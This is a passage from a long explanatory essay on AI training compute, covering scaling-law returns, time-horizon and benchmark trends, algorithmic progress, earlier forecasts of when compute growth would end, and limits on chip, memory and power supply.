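| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.154 | 30% | 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.178 | 34% | 49× |
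| Small models in Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | 1,700× |

These experiments used different text and different ways of splitting it into tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

The change in total loss is much smaller. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. A perfect predictor would reach 16.2%.

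Extrapolating Hoffmann's formula to today's models is risky. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the loss of large models from the results of small ones. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### The case for low returns

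When OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time in 2018, many readers took it as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, drew the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had contributed less to the progress they had seen, and that such fast growth would be harder to sustain.

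Someone who believed that compute had followed Moore's law would have credited the progress between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero to a sevenfold increase in compute, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. The actual increase was 5.5 orders of magnitude. If compute was responsible for the progress, each tenfold increase produced less than a sixth of the progress that person thought it did.

Garfinkel compares AI with drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the rate of discovery has stayed about the same. People in that field treat the trend as bad news, and he asks why AI should be different. One possible reason he considers is that human-level ability may require a certain amount of compute, perhaps about as much as the brain uses, and developers would reach that threshold sooner if compute grew faster. He doubts that anyone can establish both where the threshold is and that reaching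 it would be nearly enough. He also points out that a trend among the best-funded projects is weak evidence about progress if progress depends on what a typical researcher can afford.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a similar argument from the scaling laws. His essay *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, uses an older graph on which loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. He concludes that accuracy is "extraordinarily insensitive" to extra resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute.

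That figure describes total loss, including the part that more compute cannot remove. Halving only the reducible loss takes 49 to 90 times as much compute under Hoffmann's formula, and less than 2,000 times as much even with the least favourable exponent in the table. Ord is still right that returns diminish steeply. Even under the corrected fit, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year needs about two and a half years to halve the reducible loss.

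### Small drops in error and longer tasks

The usual reply is that users care whether a model can finish a task, not what its loss is, and that a small drop in error might make it much more likely to finish. Suppose a task has many steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing about 69 in a row. If its failure rate falls by a third, it has the same chance of completing about 103.

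Two measures allow the reply to be tested on real models. The time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people need. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it and fits it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's predicted score is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to that difficulty. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody tested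 both on the same questions.

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that differ in size but share the same training methods. Ability rose by about 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39 units. They found that the time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58), so an extra 0.39 units makes it about four times as long (e^(3.69 × 0.39)).

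So a tenfold increase in compute that cuts the reducible error by only a third seems to let a model do tasks four times as long, which is much more than we would expect if the steps in a task were independent. The estimate is rough, since the three Llama families taken separately give figures from 2.8 to 5.5 times. The reply to Ord also depends on the scale chosen, because the same gain that multiplies the time horizon by four adds only a fixed amount to the index. Even on the time-horizon scale, which is more favourable, task length grows more slowly than the cost of training.

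Both measures kept rising quickly through 2025 and into 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, about the same yearly gain as in 2024 and 2025.

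These trends are good evidence that progress hasn't stalled, but weaker evidence of what more compute achieves, because the models also used better methods and their developers haven't said how much compute went into them. Ho and colleagues add that benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and sometimes contain errors. Scores also depend on how much compute a model is allowed to use while answering.

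### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of its chip count and training time imply that training took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4, if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. Headlines had already declared scaling dead the previous autumn, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and many people found the new model disappointing.

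| Model | Ability (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 2.28 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units above GPT-4. With methods held fixed, ten times the compute should add 0.39 units, so the extra compute seems to have worked about as expected. But methods had also improved for two years, and Ho and colleagues estimate that this adds about 0.3 units a year, so the total gain should have been almost a full unit. By this measure the disappointment with GPT-4.5 was reasonable, especially as OpenAI's o1 had already done better.

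The o1 model was an early "reasoning model". Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further for particular uses (post-training). For reasoning models, post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Through this training, it learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

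GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was much better than GPT-4.5, although it probably used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new reasoning methods for post-training, which needed little compute. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that uses reasoning methods.

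OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and more experiments. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, and larger models produce them more slowly. OpenAI also lacked enough suitable problems and faced pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models were ahead in coding. The compute saving applied only to the final training run, not to OpenAI's growing research budget, and it would be smaller if it accounted for any training data that larger models generated for GPT-5.

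Sceptics take the episode as evidence that pre-training is no longer worthwhile. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI took the cheaper improvement first and would return to larger runs once that was used up. Both readings fit what happened. OpenAI's shift in spending shows only that larger runs were the worse investment at the time, and GPT-4.5 was still better than GPT-4o. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 came out in September 2026, but the prediction remains untested because there is no public figure for its training compute.

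Reinforcement learning can grow without adding much to total training compute only while its share is small. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one, the total is 101. Increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raises the total to 200, which is not quite double. Another 100-fold increase raises it to 10,100, about 50 times as much. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that developers might be increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, and thought they couldn't continue for much more than a year. Like the early growth in training budgets, this increase was fast because it began from almost nothing.

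Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor as well. A reasoning model can also improve by writing more tokens before it answers. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute for answering takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He concludes that most future gains from reasoning will have to come from models writing more tokens. A company pays for training once, but it pays for the extra tokens every time somebody uses the model.

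Ord's estimate comes from a few models made by one company, and researchers know much less about how reinforcement learning scales than about how pre-training does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study this. It fits the results with S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then level off. This shape is consistent with Ord's view that the fast gains won't last, although any score with a maximum of 100% has to level off eventually.

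### How fast algorithms improve

If the Llama models are a good guide, matching GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute, or 10^28 FLOP. That is about 20 times as much as the largest known training run used. Better methods clearly replaced a great deal of training compute in this case, though they also used more compute for each answer. Whether they could keep doing so depends on how fast methods improve and whether improving them itself requires compute.

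Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast algorithms improved, using 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They added the year of publication to the scaling law, so that a later model could count as having more parameters and data than it had. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold each year, much faster than compute per dollar rises.

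The trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Compute itself grew about a millionfold over that period, so even by this estimate it contributed more. A second calculation attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and 5–40% to methods.

The later benchmark study by Ho and colleagues gives a faster rate. Dividing the yearly gain in ability at fixed compute (0.297) by the gain from each unit of ln(compute) (0.168) and taking the exponential gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. The plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold, mainly because estimates of how much compute helps differ between the three Llama families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the usual assumptions could change an estimate by nearly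 a factor of ten.

Most of the gain may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han 2026), from the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares the changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, an open model, with the changes in open training data over about the same years. The data grew from nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to far larger collections, filtered by programs trained to predict what will help a model learn. The better data contributed more than the better designs, though Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that model work mattered much less.

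### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token) brings the total to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

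They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale, because the transformer's loss falls with a larger exponent as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The table extends the measured trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023.

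| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Hoffmann's division between size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Hoffmann's result also matters more at large scale. Earlier advice was to use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about 3.2-fold. The two recommendations lead to similar models at first, but the difference grows with each increase.

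By this account, 88% of the gain depends on scale. The transformer dates from 2017, but much of its benefit came later, as developers trained larger models. A decade of better methods would have given a laboratory that stayed at 10^16 FLOP only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for hardware.

This makes it less likely that better algorithms could replace compute. Past estimates of algorithmic progress include gains that developers got by scaling up, and those gains would stop growing if compute did. Progress measured against an old design is also a poor guide to future progress. As budgets grow, a mixture-of-experts transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM increases by about 63% each year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. Limited compute would also make new methods harder to find, because an idea that works well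 only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

A serious weakness of the evidence is that the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The figure of 352 extrapolates a trend across many orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent would change it a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs. Their study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

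*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Perhaps researchers developed methods that suit large scale because their budgets were growing. If so, they might respond to a limit on compute by looking for methods that work within it, and the past record would make algorithms look more dependent on compute than they have to be. The same paper shows what the pessimistic case would mean with a simple formula, in which C is ability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

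**C = min(A, T) × T**

Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Even a sudden leap in algorithms, produced by AI systems doing the research, would then bring no gains until more chips were available.

### Progress with slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find. After a while, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the budget, then:

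**growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute**

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. If the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained Llama models of different sizes on the same amount of data. Correcting for this improved the fit. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

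The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the past trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than under the past trend. This delay is longer because AI systems start further from 80% reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

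The forecast assumed that time horizons would double every seven months before the slowdown, but METR has since measured faster growth. If they doubled every four months, a time horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026 would grow to a working month by the summer of 2027, before the expected slowdown begins. The forecast's dates are therefore probably too late, but a slowdown would still delay any milestones not reached before it.

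The result also depends on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. If researchers matter too and their number keeps growing, progress slows less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes this milder forecast. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" while companies invest more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI systems will automate much of AI research once they can handle tasks tens of hours long. That would greatly increase the supply of research labour, but it would speed up progress only to the extent that the AI systems could find useful ideas without many more chips for experiments.

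## Were earlier predictions that the growth would soon end correct?

Between 2018 and 2022, several forecasters estimated how long training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months. Those who said the rate couldn't last were right, but the trend ended years before anyone ran out of money or chips. After a pause, compute started growing again at a slower rate.

### Growth since AlphaGo Zero

The table compares the largest training runs since AlphaGo Zero with the compute needed to stay on OpenAI's trend. The estimates for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok-3 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, which lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

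| Model | Date | FLOP | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero | Multiple on a 3.4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 550 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 130 | 570,000 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 310 | 3.6 million |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2,900 | 62 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3,100 | 170 million |

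A 3,100-fold increase over 93 months is 11.6 doublings, or one every eight months. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by a factor of two, the doubling time changes by less than a month.

The average combines a long stretch of slow growth with a faster one. Compute doubled only once in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, then about every six months until Grok 4. AlphaGo Zero also used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, so starting from it makes the growth look slower.

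Growth at the old rate would have cost trillions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It reaches that figure both from rental prices and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, though each method relies on xAI's vague public statements about how long the chips ran. At the same price per operation, a run 170 million times the size of AlphaGo Zero's would have cost about $27 trillion, close to a year's economic output in the United States.

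### Carey's budget limit

In July 2018, Carey asked how soon the largest run would cost more than anyone could pay. He took $10 million as the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including earlier experiments. With compute doubling every 3.5 months and its price falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, he calculated that the cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left is then:

**years left = log10(spending limit ÷ present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost**

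For private companies he assumed a limit of $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times $10 million, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, so companies could sustain the trend for 3.7 to 4.6 years. For the US government he assumed $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach that limit in 4.9 to 6 years. If specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, or about ten years in all.

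In his calculation, Carey mistakenly subtracted the yearly fall in price from 0.97, the number of years compute takes to rise tenfold. He should have used 1.03, the number of tenfold rises in a year. Correcting this makes the private limit arrive only three or four months earlier.

Counting from AlphaGo Zero's publication, Carey's forecast implied that companies would reach their spending limit between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The trend had ended by then, but not because of that limit. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, cost around $5 million, a four-thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. His forecast still holds, because he had called his dates upper bounds and said that the trend might stop sooner.

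Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a less accurate prediction in 2018, when he told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology. By mid-2023, that would have meant a training run with about a million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-4's used only 130 times as much.

Carey's assumption about prices has held up well. His estimate of $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run works out to about $1,600 per petaflop/s-day, compared with $85 for Grok 4. At that rate, prices fall tenfold about every six years, which is within his range of 4 to 12 years.

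Carey also estimated when the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. His median estimate of that compute was about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would have reached in 2021. Grok 4's training compute came close in 2025, four years later. This is weak evidence of Grok 4's abilities, because Carey's comparison assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain, and the estimates he used for simulating a brain span more than eleven orders of magnitude.

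In March 2019 a forum post, *On AI and Compute*, updated Carey's calculation and estimated that the trend would last about two and a half more years. It used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, which put eighteen years of thinking at about 10^25 FLOP. The post predicted a training run of that size within five years, even if growth slowed, and GPT-4 exceeded it about a year before that deadline.

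### Jones's case for a sudden jump

Andy Jones predicted the opposite in 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he worried that Google, Facebook and others would start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

His main argument was that large technology companies could afford to spend much more. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital projects. GPT-3's compute would have used about 1/8,000 of that combined amount at one of these companies, and a $1 billion run would have used 2.5%. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was further from market.

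Jones thought there was a hardware overhang as well. The usual estimate of GPT-3's cost assumed data-centre chips at $10,000 each and came to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. An RTX 2080 Ti gaming card cost $1,000 and was about four times as fast if the program used its special circuits for neural networks, which cut the price to $25 per petaflop/s-day. He suspected that other bottlenecks would keep anyone from reaching that price, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. He was right to suspect this, because the links between gaming cards are too slow for models of that size.

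He thought most of the other possible obstacles were weak. A model trained with 1,000 times as much compute might cost $2 per page of output to run, which is still cheap compared with paying a human writer. He was more worried about the supply of chips. GPT-3 had used about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so a few companies scaling up 100-fold at once could buy everything NVIDIA made.

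No such increase came within months. When a reader asked about it nine months later, Jones replied that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still believed there was room to scale up, but found that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought. GPT-4 arrived 32 months after his prediction with 67 times GPT-3's compute, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra exceeded 100 times after about 41 months.

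Jones correctly judged what companies could afford but expected them to want to spend it sooner than they did. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, explained the delay in the comments. Google Brain wanted research it could soon put into products, and DeepMind believed it would have to build a mind piece by piece. Only OpenAI had bet that simple methods would keep improving with more compute. Two years later, Gwern reported that both Google groups had moved a long way towards OpenAI's view.

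The increase in compute also cost less than Jones expected. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost only about 100 times as much.

### Lyzhov's stall

While Jones was conceding that the jump hadn't come, Alex Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he added seven newer models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and found that growth had stalled after OpenAI published its post. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and he put the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 at more than two years. With OpenAI's own figure for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is about two, so compute still doubled only once in a period when the trend would have produced nine doublings.

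Sevilla and colleagues thought that Lyzhov, like OpenAI, had used too few models and had wrongly assumed a single trend. Training compute for the large-scale models in their own dataset doubled every 10.7 months from 2016 to 2022. But the interval around that estimate was 7.9 to 25.6 months, so the data available in early 2022 could not rule out growth as slow as Lyzhov had found. A year later, GPT-4 showed that the pause Lyzhov had described, though real, was not the end of the growth.

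### Three limits from CSET

The most detailed forecast came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month trend until it reached limits set by cost, chip supply and coordination between chips.

The paper priced compute at $450 per petaflop/s-day, the cost of renting Google's TPUs if the chips always ran at full speed. If the trend continued, a model using about a million petaflop/s-days would be trained by the end of 2021, at a cost of $450 million. The paper then compared the costs of later models with those of famous public projects.

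| Cost of the largest model on the trend | Date reached |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper compute hardly changes these dates. If the price halved every two years, the cost would still double every four months, and the trend would reach US GDP only eleven months later. Errors in the spending benchmarks also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP, about four times the share that Carey gives for NASA's whole budget at its peak. Using Carey's figure would move the Apollo date by only seven months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had, since GPT-3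 fell well below their trend line.

It had. Even Grok 4, in 2025, cost only about a seventh as much as the fusion laboratory.

Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, each performing 163 trillion operations per second and lasting three years. By December 2025, a model on the trend would need every one of those chips for three years, or about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. They knew that 35 million was probably far too high, because they had assumed that data centres' share of NVIDIA's revenue was also their share of its chips. But they noted that even a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year.

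The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reports on data published in January 2026, provides a basis for estimating the actual chip supply at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it, counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Running at a third of peak speed, 15 million H100-equivalents would need about ten years to train the model that the trend required, but could have trained Grok 4 in a little over a day. Chip supply would indeed have stopped the trend, but it was far from preventing the training runs that companies actually attempted.

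Lohn and Musser called coordination "arguably the main impediment". The Megatron-Turing model of 2021 trained on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them, and some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further. Of the predicted limits, developers have most clearly overcome this one. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would have required about 56,000 chips running at once even if training had lasted six months.

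Lohn and Musser also correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly. But they advised governments to concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of outspending rivals on compute. Compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a country that took this advice literally would have fallen behind quickly.

### Why the limits moved

Carey and CSET compared a growing cost with limits that they held fixed or let rise only slowly, but spending and chip supply have since risen a great deal. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site has cost $35 billion, more than Carey thought any company could put into one experiment. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These sums show that a 2017 research budget was a poor guide to what companies would later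 be willing to spend on AI. They don't show that anyone would spend $20 billion on a single run, because they also cover serving customers and many smaller experiments.

In 2019, a reader of *On AI and Compute* wrote that if a new use for processors attracted enough money, manufacturers would build more factories, and the chips might not even become more expensive. The post's author replied that cost mattered more than production capacity. The reader was right about capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since.

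The slowdown also means that raising the spending limit prolongs growth by more. When the cost of the largest run doubled every 3.4 months, a tenfold higher budget allowed only eleven more months of growth, which is why Lohn and Musser could worry little about errors in their estimates. With costs rising 3.5-fold a year, the same increase allows 22 months. The accuracy of today's forecasts therefore depends much more on estimating the limits correctly.

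## How much chip, memory and power capacity is left for AI to take?

AI first took over gaming cards, and then production lines for advanced processors and memory that had mainly served phones, computers and games. Chipmakers can switch these lines to AI chips quickly, but can switch each line only once. AI still uses a small part of the world's advanced processor production, but it may already use more than half of the memory production.

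### AI's share of chip production

In an AI chip, logic dies (small pieces of silicon) do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed them data, and advanced packaging joins the two with short, dense wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced dies and does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

Epoch AI estimates how much of each component went to NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, in 2025.

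| Component | Share taken by the four designers | Other important uses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3–5 nanometres) | about 12% | phones, PCs, networking |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% | few |
| HBM | over 90% | few |

The estimates multiply chip sales by the silicon and memory in each chip, so any error in the sales figures carries over to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower share for packaging, 80–85%, after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025.

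Packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when memory replaced it. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls closed that market. The four designers then bought nearly all the HBM that Chinese customers no longer could. NVIDIA's B300 chip carries 288 GB of HBM, twice as much as the H200. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between 2024 and 2025.

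AI's share of all DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones, is a better measure of spare capacity than its 90% share of HBM. Manufacturers make HBM almost entirely for AI, and they can make more of it on lines that used to produce DRAM. Newman, in Second Thoughts, cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027. If that's right, taking the remaining 31% would give AI only 1.45 times as much memory.

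### Why growth slows as the share rises

The amount of new AI computing power depends on how many wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut dies) go to AI:

**new AI compute per year = advanced wafers made × AI's share × compute per wafer**

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If compute per wafer rises by 35% a year and wafer production by 15%, AI's share of wafers has to grow 1.6-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.35 ÷ 1.15) to sustain that growth. Starting from 12% in 2025, the share would reach 50% in 2028 and 81% in 2029, and it would have to exceed 100% in 2030. Once the share stops rising, new compute would grow only 1.55-fold a year (1.35 × 1.15), doubling every 19 months instead of every nine.

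The limit may come sooner. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the world to add 30 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, August 2026). In the interview, the host recalled Patel's earlier estimate that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation of AI chips, takes about 61,000 advanced logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At that rate, the 50 GW added in 2027 would need about 3 million logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of advanced logic wafers in 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million. If supply grows 15% a year, it would reach about 4.4 million in 2027, and AI would take about 70% of it.

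Until AI reaches the limit, its chip designers can outbid other customers for logic wafers. One buyer can dominate an advanced process, as Apple did in 2023 when it took around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production. Once AI reaches the limit, growth depends on new factories. The podcast's host estimates that $6 billion of factory investment is enough to produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year, which is little compared with what those chips can earn. But Patel thinks suppliers react slowly, especially those furthest from the final customer. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the machines that print the finest circuits, only recently accepted that it would need to make enough for 100 machines a year by 2030.

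### Has AI computing capacity grown a thousandfold?

Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the beginning of 2022 and May 2026, which would require growth of 4.9 times a year. Epoch AI finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which multiplies capacity by about 175 over the same 52 months. Newman also writes in the same essay that capacity doubles every seven months, which implies about 170-fold growth over that period.

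The size of today's stock also makes the larger figure hard to believe. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15 million H100s. If that grows 3.3 times a year, it reaches 23 million by May 2026. A thousandth of that is 23,000 H100s, or about 73,000 of the older A100s. OpenAI alone probably used 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4 in 2022, and NVIDIA reportedly shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs of all kinds that year.

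The thousandfold figure may be so high because of when the data starts. Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so a running total of sales starts with a single quarter of one company's chips and leaves out everything installed earlier. This omission also inflates the rate of 3.3, so even 175 is probably too high. Newman's broader point still holds, since even a hundredfold increase in just over four years would have been impossible without factories that could switch products.

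Growth in chip sales has slowed since the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Total capacity can't keep growing faster than sales for long, because recent sales soon make up most of it. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, annual growth in total capacity will fall from 3.3-fold towards 2.5-fold.

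### The shortages of 2026

Users noticed a shortage of computing power in late March 2026, when some of Anthropic's heaviest users hit their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers their sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while four million developers a week were using its coding assistant. Newman reports that rental prices for H100s, which had been falling as the chips aged, began to rise sharply.

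Usage limits are partly a pricing decision. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher interviewed in the article, says that AI companies currently prefer limiting use to raising prices. The limits show that demand exceeds supply at today's prices, but they don't show by how much.

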